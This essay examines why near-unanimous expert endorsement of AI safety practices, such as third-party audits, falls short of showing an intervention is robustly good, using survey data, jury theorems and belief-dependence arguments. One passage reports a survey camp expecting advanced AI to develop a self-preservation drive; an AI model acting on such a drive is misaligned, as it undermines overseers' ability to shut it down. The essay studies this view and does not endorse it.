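# Why broad expert endorsement does not establish that an AI intervention is robustly good

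## What have experts endorsed, and what more does "robustly good" claim?

An AI intervention is an action meant to make the development or use of artificial intelligence go better, such as a law, a research programme, or a company practice like testing a model before release. Few interventions have a track record long enough to study, so people who argue for one often cite expert opinion. Experts endorse an intervention when they judge that somebody should carry it out. They do this in surveys, open letters and public pledges, and they are nearly unanimous about some interventions. These endorsements are good evidence of what experts favour, but they leave open whether an intervention would do good, and whether it would still do good if some of the experts' own assumptions about AI proved false.

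### Fifty practices and 51 experts

In the spring of 2023, seven researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies AI policy, wanted to know which safety practices already had broad support. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists 50 statements they drew up about what "AGI labs" should do. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. An AGI lab is a company with the stated goal of building AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The researchers took the statements from practices that individual companies already followed or had announced, proposals in the literature, and conversations with colleagues.

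The survey team invited 92 people and got 51 replies, a response rate of 55.4%. The sample was purposive rather than random. The team first chose sectors (companies, universities, civil society and a residual group), then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and finally added some individuals from elsewhere. Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2), or chose "I don't know". They had to answer thirty of the statements and could skip the other twenty. The team collected names and ratings in separate forms to keep the answers anonymous.

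For the average statement, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed, and only 4.5% of all 2,285 ratings expressed any disagreement. All 50 statements had a positive mean score, and 49 had a majority in favour. Seven practices reached 98% agreement, or 50 of 51 respondents. These included evaluations for dangerous capabilities, risk assessment before deployment, red teaming (hiring outsiders to attack a model and find its faults) and third-party model audits.

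The audit item reads, in full: "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." A third-party audit is an examination of an AI model or company by an outside body. The item leaves most details open, including what the auditors would get to see and whether a bad finding would stop the release. The median respondent finished the whole survey in 11 minutes. At that pace, even someone who skipped every optional statement had about 22 seconds for each of the others, which is enough time to recognise an attractive idea but not to work out how it might go wrong.

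Support was slightly lower for statements that came closer to a specific course of action. The general statement that companies should put "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models had a mean of 1.8. Releasing models in stages had a mean of 1.3, as did withholding open release unless the company can show that it is safe. Offering powerful models only through a controlled programming interface had a mean of 1.2, even though that statement asked companies only to "strongly consider" it. Schuett and colleagues suspect that these deployment statements were still too general, since the right strategy depends on circumstances. Whether or not they are right, the scores reflect the wording of each statement as well as respondents' views of the practice. The statement that companies should notify one another before deploying powerful models had the lowest mean, 0.4, with 28.9% of respondents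 neither agreeing nor disagreeing and another 15.8% answering that they did not know.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They think that respondents would have agreed less if the items had specified exactly how to carry out each practice. They regard the abstraction as "a feature, not a bug", because companies and standard-setters can build on broad support for an idea and the details can follow. They concede that their list of experts probably leaned towards people they already knew, and that those who replied may differ from those who did not. The scale gave respondents no room for reasons. The statements also did not mention timing, so one person may have read "now" where another read "as we approach AGI". They say that the ratings express a view of each practice's overall idea and leave the "why", "how" and "when" open. *New Survey*, a summary that Schuett, Dreksler and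 colleagues published that June, repeats that future work has to settle the details.

The 98% gets more attention than an online workshop the team held on 5 May 2023, while the survey was still running. The workshop was open to the people on the team's invitation list, and 21 attended. Asked what stood in the way of best practices, participants named, among other things, the lack of proper evaluation criteria for model audits. Their unanswered questions included how outsiders could scrutinise a model without exposing sensitive information, and what a robust auditing ecosystem would consist of. People can sensibly support a practice before they know how to carry it out, but their support is then not evidence for any particular way of doing it.

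### Two evaluators read the survey

Two years later the Unjournal, which commissions and publishes evaluations of research, had two evaluators assess the paper. The Unjournal (2025) reports that both rated it highly and found it valuable for policy, and discloses a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation. Both had reservations about what readers can conclude from the result. The first evaluator writes that safety-minded respondents were probably over-represented, and that it is difficult to treat abstract agreement as a guide to real implementation (The Unjournal, *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, 2025).

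David_reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025), who managed the evaluations, give longer extracts in a forum post, *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*. The first evaluator objects that the items mostly capture agreement in principle and never make respondents face a trade-off, and asks whether they would still support red teaming or third-party audits "if they significantly delayed product releases". We can't tell from the 2023 data, because none of the statements specified a trade-off. Most respondents might have accepted a delay of a month but not a year, or they might have accepted both.

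The second evaluator noticed that the design was partly circular. The team took some of its statements from what companies already did or planned to do, then put them to a sample in which 25 of the 51 respondents worked at AGI labs. Lab staff may to some extent have been endorsing their own employers' practices or plans. This concern applies to third-party audits, which Schuett and colleagues give as their example of a practice that a company had already planned, citing an announcement from OpenAI. A company's plan and its employees' approval of that plan are closer to one piece of evidence than to two, though this doesn't count against audits themselves.

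### What later surveys asked

Researchers have surveyed experts several times since, and some of the newer questions are closer to what a decision-maker needs to know. In a 2024 survey, one team asked 76 specialists how effective various measures would be against the systemic risks of general-purpose AI, such as threats to critical infrastructure and democratic processes. These ratings are still forecasts, but they at least concern the measures' effects.

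On the technical side, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of work on AI reliability and security for *Expert Survey*. Fifty-three did so, each rating only areas they knew. They scored two statements for each area. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. The team multiplied the two mean scores to calculate each area's "promise", with a maximum of 25.

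These questions are much better than "should companies do this?" because they name a goal, a threshold and a sum of money. But respondents rate the importance statement on the assumption that the research succeeds and somebody uses it. They can therefore agree strongly without considering whether that success might make something else worse, which is what matters most for robustness. The samples are also small. The top-ranked area, predicting what abilities emerge as models grow, got its perfect importance score of 5.00 from three people. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out policy and governance, so their ranking provides no evidence about a requirement to commission audits.

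The headline result is that 52 of the 53 respondents (98%) rated at least one research direction as both important and tractable. The 2023 figure was also 98%, but it meant that fifty people had agreed with the same sentence, whereas these 52 respondents could in principle each have chosen a different direction.

A larger study came close to measuring what experts think mitigation would achieve. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which respondents see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. For each of 24 risks, experts who knew the area divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario,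 with no additional measures against AI risks, and for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario. Expected severity was lower with mitigations for all 24 risks. For dangerous AI capabilities, the mean probability of a catastrophe (for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) was 12% with mitigations, compared with 21.5% under business as usual.

That drop is an estimate of what an unspecified set of efforts would do, so it can't be read as an estimate for the endorsed measures. The experts learned only that organisations and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because a more specific one, such as a share of national income, might have anchored people on numbers without a clear meaning. They accept that different experts may therefore have pictured different sets of policies.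 The word "cost-effective" seems at least as serious a problem, because it leaves respondents little room to answer that the efforts would fail, let alone backfire. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations would work or how tractable each risk was, and they list costs and side-effects among the matters they did not examine.

*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) describes an older survey, for which the think tank Rethink Priorities approached 229 people with knowledge of AI governance in October and November 2022 and received 107 responses. It asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", defined as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than any particular intervention. Approving a goal therefore did not mean approving a particular measure. Unlike Schuett and colleagues,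 Rethink Priorities also asked respondents to describe their "theory of victory", the overall plan by which they thought humanity could manage the arrival of very powerful AI, and to estimate how likely a catastrophe was and when such AI would come. With those answers, an analyst can check whether support for a goal depends on a worldview, meaning the set of assumptions about AI risk, institutions and incentives from which a person judges.

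Other recent statements of consensus concern problems or research priorities rather than effects or particular measures. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found that almost all their respondents thought governments were failing to keep pace with AI. People who agree on that may still want opposite remedies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a "high level of agreement" on what safety researchers should work on. Its contributors say they designed it to summarise points of agreement among researchers across the world. That makes it useful to governments looking for common ground, but a poor way to measure how far researchers agree.

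### What "robustly good" adds

An expert who endorses an intervention is at most expressing a view about its sign (whether its overall effect would be good or bad). Calling the intervention robustly good is a stronger claim. It means that the intervention, as it would actually be carried out, is better than not acting under every plausible set of assumptions.

A little notation makes the difference easier to see. Write V(a, w) for the expected value of carrying out version *a* of an intervention if worldview *w* is correct, and V(0, w) for the expected value of not acting. A version is one concrete way of doing what a general phrase describes. Let *a\** be the version that companies or governments would in fact adopt. The intervention is robustly good if

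V(a\*, w) > V(0, w) for every plausible w.

When expert number *i* ticks "agree", the most that anyone can read into the tick is

V(aᵢ, wᵢ) > V(0, wᵢ),

where *aᵢ* is the version which that expert had in mind and *wᵢ* is that expert's own worldview. The survey adds up people. Robustness ranges over assumptions, and it holds the version fixed. Fifty ticks cover at most fifty combinations of version and worldview, probably far fewer distinct ones, and the combination that turns out to matter may not be among them.

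"Every plausible worldview" is a severe standard, and people can dispute what counts as plausible, since an imaginative critic can always think of one more way for things to go wrong. *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) treats robustness as a matter of degree. An intervention is robust to the extent that the argument for its being good on balance does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, including undiscovered ways it could backfire. This definition is easier to use because it allows one measure to be called more robust than another without proof that either is perfectly safe.

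DiGiovanni, who credits the framework to Anni Leskelä, splits robustness into two parts. One is outcome robustness, which means that moving the quantity an intervention targets in the intended direction would be good on balance. For example, slowing down the leading AI company might give everyone more time for safety work, or it might hand the lead to a less careful rival. If whether the slowdown is good or bad depends on which of these happens, and nobody can say which will, the aim is not outcome-robust, however well someone pursues it. DiGiovanni's own example is that nobody can say with confidence whether it would be better for humans or for AI systems with their own goals to settle space, because each category covers such different futures.

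Implementation robustness concerns the means. The intervention has to move the quantity as intended, without side effects whose harm outweighs the gain. Safety work, for example, is supposed to make AI systems less likely to escape human control, but it may make companies complacent, so that they take greater risks and the danger rises. Or the work may reduce that danger but make another disaster more likely, such as a war between great powers with new weapons. DiGiovanni warns that it is easy to check one part and conclude that an intervention is robust without checking the other.

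This is hard to apply to the 2023 audit item because the item doesn't specify a target quantity. Audits might be meant to lower the chance that a company releases a dangerous model, to inform the public, or to make staff more careful because someone will be checking. Each aim would need its own argument that more of it is better, and each would call for a different sort of audit. The respondents who agreed with the item may have had any of these aims in mind.

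### From agreement to robustness in five steps

People who move from a survey result to a claim about robustness seldom write out the route. Set down in full, it runs roughly like this:

1. Nearly all of the experts whom someone asked say that companies should carry out intervention X.
2. Nearly all of them therefore believe that X would do more good than harm.
3. So many experts are unlikely to be wrong together, so X would do more good than harm.
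4. What companies or governments will do under the name of X is what the experts had in mind, so the real version would do more good than harm.
5. This would remain true if the experts' assumptions about AI, institutions or incentives turned out to be mistaken, so X is robustly good.

Only the first step reports what respondents said. The others rest on five premises. If any premise is false, the argument fails, but that doesn't show that X is a bad idea. Schuett and colleagues do not argue all the way to step 5. They offer their findings as a foundation for standards and regulation, although one of the Unjournal's evaluators thought that even some of their advice to companies on risk management went beyond what the results supported.

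The second step follows from the first only if the answers are sincere, which anonymity can help with but cannot guarantee. Respondents may also read "should" more loosely. A respondent may sincerely tick "agree" because they think companies owe the public an outside check, whatever it achieves, without predicting its effects.

Step 3 requires the judgements to be largely independent. If fifty people formed their view from the same few arguments, their agreement adds little to the judgement of any one of them. The 2023 respondents came from a small field in which many people know one another. Of the 33 who let the team publish their names, eleven gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation. Colleagues often disagree, but the views of eleven people at one company are not eleven independent pieces of evidence. A Delphi study introduces dependence by design, since respondents learn from one another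 between rounds. This may well improve the final answer, but it makes agreement on that answer less informative.

Step 3 also requires experts who are competent to judge how a measure would work out, which depends on how managers, regulators and rival firms react to it. Someone can know a great deal about language models and rather little about those reactions. Schuett and colleagues suggest that future surveys include scholars of organisations, safety engineers, and people from industries with a history of outside inspection, such as aviation and nuclear power. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their own panel members are specialists in AI risk without a track record of accurate predictions. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than proven forecasters do.

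The fourth step requires that the experts all judged the same version of the intervention, and that this is the version that will be implemented. Timing alone could make this false. An audit that a company commissions next month, using the methods auditors have now, differs from one it commissions years later for a far more capable model, and the 2023 statement covers both.

The last premise is that respondents considered how the measure could backfire, including in ways that look likely only from a worldview they do not hold. None of the 50 statements was about backfiring, so the ratings cannot show whether anyone considered it. A worldview that nobody on the invitation list held had no influence on the percentages, but a claim of robustness has to cover it if it is plausible. The one respondent out of 51 who did not agree that companies should commission audits hardly matters to a question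 about majority opinion. However, a single plausible set of assumptions under which audits backfire is enough to defeat a claim of robustness, and that respondent may have had one in mind that the survey gave them no place to record.

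## How much does agreement prove when experts share assumptions?

When 50 of 51 experts favour a measure, the strength of that evidence depends on how they came to agree. The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer, that each member has the same probability *p*, above one half, of choosing the right one, and that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under those conditions a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If *p* is 60%, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three and about 93% of the time in a group of 51. If *p* is only 40%, larger groups do worse, and the majority in a group of 51 is right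 about 7% of the time.

Near-unanimity should be far stronger evidence than a bare majority. Suppose that 51 experts are each right 60% of the time about whether a measure would do more good than harm. (The 60% is invented, and nothing in the surveys reveals the true figure.) An expert endorses a good measure with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4, so each endorsement multiplies the odds that the measure is good by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Each refusal divides them by 1.5. Fifty endorsements and one refusal give

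1.5⁵⁰ ÷ 1.5 = 1.5⁴⁹ ≈ 425 million.

Someone who began at even odds should end at about 425 million to one. Hardly anyone would trust a survey that much, and the weak point is the assumption that the experts judge independently. If all 51 experts instead read the same argument and repeat its conclusion, they are all wrong whenever the argument is. If such arguments are right 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to one, the same as after asking a single expert.

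Dependence among experts can make some of their votes redundant, and it can also make the group less competent than its members. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, which applies jury theorems to disputes among philosophers, discusses this second possibility as an objection. It would happen, for example, if everybody deferred to the most confident person in the room and that person had worse judgement than the rest.

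### How many opinions do 51 experts hold?

Most real groups fall somewhere between full independence and pure repetition. To put a number on this, suppose that each of *n* experts estimates how much good a measure would do, and that each estimate misses the truth by an error with variance σ². Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between any two experts' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The sum of all the errors has a variance made up of *n* terms of σ², one per expert, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², two for each pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

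(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With *m* fully independent experts it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of opinions, meaning the number of independent judgements that would carry the same information:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Effective opinions, 51 experts | Effective opinions, 510 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 510 |
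| 0.01 | 34 | 84 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the information. It also limits how much a larger sample can add, because the effective number of opinions can never exceed 1/ρ. The formula applies to averages rather than votes, but as a crude guide, 8.5 concurring opinions from people who are right 60% of the time give odds of about 31 to one, and 3.2 give less than four to one. Those odds are still useful, but far below 425 million to one.

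### When more agreement is weaker evidence

The formula treats dependence as constant. Dependence could also come from a rare fault that affects everyone at once, and then more agreement can be weaker evidence than less. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a model of police identity parades, in which a witness normally picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. But one parade in a hundred is faulty, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description, and then each witness picks the suspect with 90% probability, whether or not the suspect is guilty. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. After the third witness, each further identification lowers that probability, because many identifications without a dissent suggest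 a faulty parade.

Gunn and colleagues find the same intuition in the Talmud, according to which a defendant went free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin voted to convict. They admit that judges talk to one another, so the researchers' exact curves are probably wrong for this case.

The same reasoning carries over to a survey. Start at even odds that a measure is good. Suppose that experts normally endorse a good measure 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, but that one survey item in a hundred is so appealing that 98% of experts endorse it whatever its merits. The chance of exactly 50 endorsements out of 51 is then:

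- for an ordinary item about a good measure, 51 × 0.8⁵⁰ × 0.2 = 0.000146;
- for an ordinary item about a bad measure, practically zero;
- for an item that appeals to everyone, 51 × 0.98⁵⁰ × 0.02 = 0.371.

(The factor of 51 is there because any of the 51 could be the one who doesn't agree.) Weighting ordinary items at 99% and universally appealing ones at 1% gives

good measure: 0.99 × 0.000146 + 0.01 × 0.371 = 0.00386
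bad measure: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.371 = 0.00371

and the probability that the measure is good is 0.00386 / (0.00386 + 0.00371), or about 51%. Fifty endorsements have taught us almost nothing.

Forty-one endorsements would have been much stronger evidence that the measure is good. An ordinary good measure gets exactly 41 about 14% of the time, whereas an item that appeals to everyone gets exactly 41 about once in 17 million surveys, so a measure with 41 endorsements is almost certainly good. The probability that the measure is good drops steeply at higher counts, from 99% at 47 endorsements to 87% at 48 and 60% at 49.

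This result depends heavily on the 80% figure. If good measures normally draw 95% agreement and bad ones 5%, then 50 out of 51 is an ordinary score for a good measure, and the probability rises to 98%. The rate of universally appealing measures matters less, since cutting it from one in a hundred to one in a thousand only raises the probability from 51% to 58%. The example also assumes that universally appealing measures are as likely to be bad as good. Gunn and colleagues consider what happens without that symmetry, and their answer applies here too. If four in five such measures are good, 50 endorsements leave the probability at about 80%.

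The invented numbers do not fit the 2023 survey of safety practices. If experts endorsed good measures only 80% of the time, an ordinary item would reach 50 or more endorsements about once in 6,400 tries. In the survey, seven of the fifty items reached that level. So either good measures commonly draw much more than 80% agreement, in which case the 98% for third-party audits is real evidence in their favour, or items that attract agreement regardless of merit are far more common than one in a hundred. The percentages fit both explanations, and telling them apart would require a record of how experts rate measures that later turn out badly. The survey has no such record, because it contained no statement that a majority rejected.

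### Does a follower's opinion count?

Experts' errors can coincide because one copied another, or because one checked another's reasoning and missed the same flaw. Philosophers disagree about how much the second person's opinion is worth in such cases. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson should side with the more numerous experts, and imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Write *H* for the claim in question, for instance that audits would do more good than harm. A layperson who hears that experts X and Y both accept it should multiply the odds on *H* by

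Suppose H is the hypothesis that an AI intervention is robustly good, and experts X and Y both accept it. Their acceptance multiplies the odds of H by [P(X accepts | H) / P(X accepts | not H)] × [P(Y accepts | X accepts, H) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, not H)]. The second factor measures how much evidence Y's acceptance adds once we know that X accepts. If shared assumptions make Y likely to agree with X whether or not H is true, this factor is close to 1 and Y's agreement adds little evidence.

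The first bracket measures how much evidence X's opinion provides alone, and the second measures what Y's agreement adds. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, but equally often whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement is further evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Y can meet that condition even after learning the whole argument from X, by looking for objections X never considered and being ready to change position if one holds up.

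Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument is not true in general and that the formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Coady gives a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side, but acknowledges an important related truth, which economists have studied as information cascades. In a cascade, people who can see what others chose stop acting on what they know themselves, so a long run of identical choices may reflect only what the first few people knew.

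Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that agreement can count as extra evidence even when one person's belief depends on another's. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates her argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checked the working before copying, their shared answer is more likely to be right than an unchecked one. If he only made sure that Beth was good at logic, his copying is still some evidence that she is reliable. His answer adds nothing only if he would have copied anyone, and Lackey blames this on his irrationality rather than on dependence itself.

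Barnett accepts much of this but describes a case it cannot account for. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, and one person judges it by head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time. When a chicken passes, the millions judge it male and the one person judges it female. Everyone is rational, has applied their method correctly and has copied nobody, yet the chicken is no more likely to be male than female. Barnett concludes that the weight of agreement depends on whether one could have predicted it. If learning one person's opinion lets you predict another's with certainty, their opinions count as only one.

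The chicken case seems a better model of an expert survey than the guru case. Schuett's respondents were not blindly following anyone, but people who have learned to judge policies in the same way can each judge carefully and still make the same mistake. Suppose most of them thought of AI audits by analogy with financial audits. If the analogy is misleading, applying it carefully would not correct the error.

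Shared assumptions also limit critical checking. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, points out that the more insular a community is, the more easily its members' beliefs survive their own conscientious reflection, because they reflect with ideas the community gave them. Her examples are cults and white supremacists, but the point also applies to less extreme groups. Someone who checks a colleague's argument while sharing the same assumptions will notice errors in the reasoning more readily than errors in those assumptions.

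Independence doesn't guarantee good judgement either. *Value of independence between experts* disputes a recent proof that agreement is better evidence when the experts are more autonomous, arguing that statistical independence does not itself make a group more reliable. Condorcet's theorem already requires each expert to be more likely right than wrong. Fifty strangers who have never thought about auditing could be independent of one another, but their agreement about it would be weak evidence.

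### What would explain the agreement?

Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, thinks that causal independence is the wrong test. Experts who argue with one another usually reach better conclusions than they would alone, and large groups do well partly because they divide up the work and rely on each other's results. Both practices make their views dependent. Miller asks instead what best explains a consensus. The best explanation may be that the members know something, but it may also be luck, a common bias or a decision to present a united front. Knowledge is the likeliest explanation if three conditions hold, each of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

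- **Social calibration.** The members use the same standards of evidence and the same basic concepts, so that they are really agreeing about one thing.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** The consensus draws on varied lines of evidence that all seem to point the same way.
- **Social diversity.** The members differ in background, interests and sources of money, so that no common influence is a better explanation.

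Several unrelated influences can mislead a whole field, even without one bias that everybody shares, if they happen to favor the same conclusion. Miller describes such a case. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, although bacteria were to blame. An eminent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, and accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in the stomach. Drug companies also earned more from lifelong acid treatment than they would have from one course of antibiotics. A survey of gastroenterologists in 1970 would presumably have found them nearly unanimous that acid was the cause.

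A thought experiment shows why the third condition is separate from the second. Suppose studies of many different kinds all found that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and you then learned that tobacco companies had paid for every one of them. The evidence would look as varied as before, but the funding would explain the agreement better than the finding being true.

It is doubtful that the support for third-party audits meets the calibration condition, because the survey item left so much of the audit unspecified. Miller discusses the philosopher Steve Fuller's view that agreement among poll respondents is a model case of an "accidental" consensus, since nobody has checked that they understood the question alike or agreed for compatible reasons. The ratings provide no information about consilience, because respondents did not say what evidence they relied on. Diversity is the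 easiest condition for outsiders to examine.

### What AI experts have in common

Schuett and colleagues looked for people with knowledge of AGI safety and governance, judging this partly by their publications and partly by their roles at relevant organisations. This is a sensible way to find specialists, but it favours people the field has already recognised. Of the 33 respondents whose names are public, 21 listed affiliations with five institutions: eleven with Google DeepMind, eight with Oxford, Cambridge or Berkeley, and two with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. One respondent worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the survey. The team also reminded people at its workshop to fill in the questionnaire, which stayed open for three more days, so some may have answered after an hour's discussion with the others.

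Respondents' overall enthusiasm varied somewhat with their employer. On the scale from −2 to 2, respondents from AGI labs had a mean rating of 1.54, those from civil society 1.36 and academics 1.16. Schuett and colleagues report that the gaps between the labs and the other two groups are statistically significant, with *p*-values below 0.001. However, their test statistic for labs against academia is 325,295, which is possible only if they compared individual ratings rather than people (with 25 people in one group and 13 in the other, it could not exceed 325). One respondent's fifty ratings are not independent of one another, so the difference is less certain than the *p*-value suggests. They found no significant difference between sectors on any single item, though the survey could easily have missed one with groups this small.

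The questionnaire covered gender and sector but not funding, so it can't show how many respondents shared a funder. Funding can matter a good deal in other fields. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. That is a reason to check whether a common funder has biased AI experts, though it doesn't show that one has.

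The most direct evidence on shared assumptions comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Their opinions fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that others were overstating the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and wanted more caution. The safety researchers in the sample firmly held the second view. On a scale from 1 to 5, their mean agreement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI was 1.29, compared with 2.93 among academics.

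The camps also differed in what they had read. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) at least fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk stems from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. The causation could equally run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, and their opinions hardly changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that reading alone explains the difference, because respondents spent only a few minutes on one article.

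These camps are loosely defined. Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation was at least 0.25, so linked beliefs may share only about 6% of their variance. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied. Safety researchers made up less than a tenth of the sample, and most of them came from one fellowship programme, which also funded the study. A sharp contrast between safety researchers and everyone else may therefore partly reflect views particular to that programme's fellows.

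Even so, the survey shows how people who disagree can endorse the same general statement. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. Insiders may not know how divided they are, either. CaML, a research group polling alignment researchers and readers of an online forum, reports that people it spoke to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands.

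How much a result like the 98% proves depends on which camps the respondents belong to. If a survey draws mainly on one camp, near-unanimity is largely predictable from the invitation list, and by Barnett's rule it should count for little. If members of both camps endorse a measure, their agreement is stronger evidence than the same number of endorsements from one camp, because it persists when some of the assumptions change. The 2023 survey included no question about respondents' beliefs on AI risk, so nobody can sort its ratings by camp, which is possible with the Rethink Priorities data.

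### What it would take to measure ρ

ρ is the correlation between experts' errors, so it can't be estimated from agreement alone. Two excellent doctors, for example, agree about most patients because both are right. To estimate ρ, a researcher needs questions whose answers eventually become known. The researcher could ask a panel to forecast the effects of measures that are about to begin, such as whether an audit will delay a release or find a fault that the company's own staff had missed. Once the results are in, the researcher would calculate each expert's error on each question and how strongly the errors of each pair of experts correlate. Comparing pairs of colleagues with pairs from different organisations would give an idea of how much a common employer adds to ρ, and the same could be done for shared funders and shared reading.

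We cannot calculate an estimate from the 2023 ratings, because every statement was about what companies should do and there is no known answer to check the ratings against. The values of 0.1 and 0.3 above are therefore illustrations. An easier but rougher substitute would be to ask respondents which arguments persuaded them and where they met them. If fifty people named the same two papers, the number of independent opinions would probably be closer to two than to fifty.

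The arithmetic can also help decide whom to invite next. If ρ is 0.1, surveying another 459 experts from the same circles would raise the effective number of opinions from 8.5 to 9.8. Surveying two outsiders instead would raise it to 10.5, if they were equally competent and their errors were unrelated to anyone else's.

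## Do experts say what they believe?

Correcting for correlated judgement is only worthwhile if experts' answers reflect their judgements. Experts can tick "agree" without believing that a measure would do good, for at least four reasons. They may want to look responsible, or they may tend to agree with any statement put to them. They may hope that their answer will influence policy. Or they may have doubts but keep quiet because all their colleagues seem convinced.

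### Social desirability

Social desirability bias is people's tendency to give the answer others will approve of instead of the one they believe. Direct questions can't measure it, so survey researchers sometimes use list experiments. They show one random group a list of, say, three harmless statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive one, and ask everyone only how many are true. If the first group averages 1.2 and the second 1.4, about 20% of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which people did.

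Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, tried this with workers on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. The sensitive statement was that the worker had used an AI tool to help complete a study. Of 504 workers asked directly, 11.3% admitted it. The lists, given to another 1,996 workers, produced an estimate of 14.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

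On that evidence the direct answers look honest. But Sehgal and colleagues also had the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68.4% of them had used it on at least one study. About 63% of the survey's respondents were weekly users. If they behaved like the 408, at least 43% of the whole survey sample had used ChatGPT on a study, roughly three times as many as either method found. Some respondents may have forgotten, since only 13.5% of the 408 had used ChatGPT on 2% or more of their submissions. Others may have doubted that the list would hide their answer. Either way, anonymity did not make the self-reports accurate, and a list experiment that finds no bias doesn't prove there is none.

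### Acquiescence

Some people agree with a statement more or less regardless of its content. In the 1970s, the American survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a random part of a national sample whether individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60% agreed. They asked another part whether social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and about 57% agreed. These figures add up to 117%, so at least about a sixth of the public would have agreed with whichever version they heard.

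One explanation for acquiescence, which *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* summarises, is that we automatically accept a statement as we understand it and reconsider it only afterwards. Reconsidering takes effort, so a respondent who lacks the ability or motivation to do it simply agrees. *Clusters of cultures* notes that acquiescence is more common among people with little education, so experts should be less prone to it than the general public. But the same work also mentions taxing questionnaires as a contributing cause, and a busy expert can answer a long list of statements as carelessly as anyone else.

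### Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran describes preference falsification, in which people misstate what they want because of social pressure. He argues that a person deciding what to say in public weighs the damage honesty would do to their reputation against the discomfort of hiding their real opinion. They give little weight to the effect on policy, because one voice seldom changes the outcome. That damage to their reputation depends on how many others have already spoken out, so each person has a threshold for how many must do so before they will.

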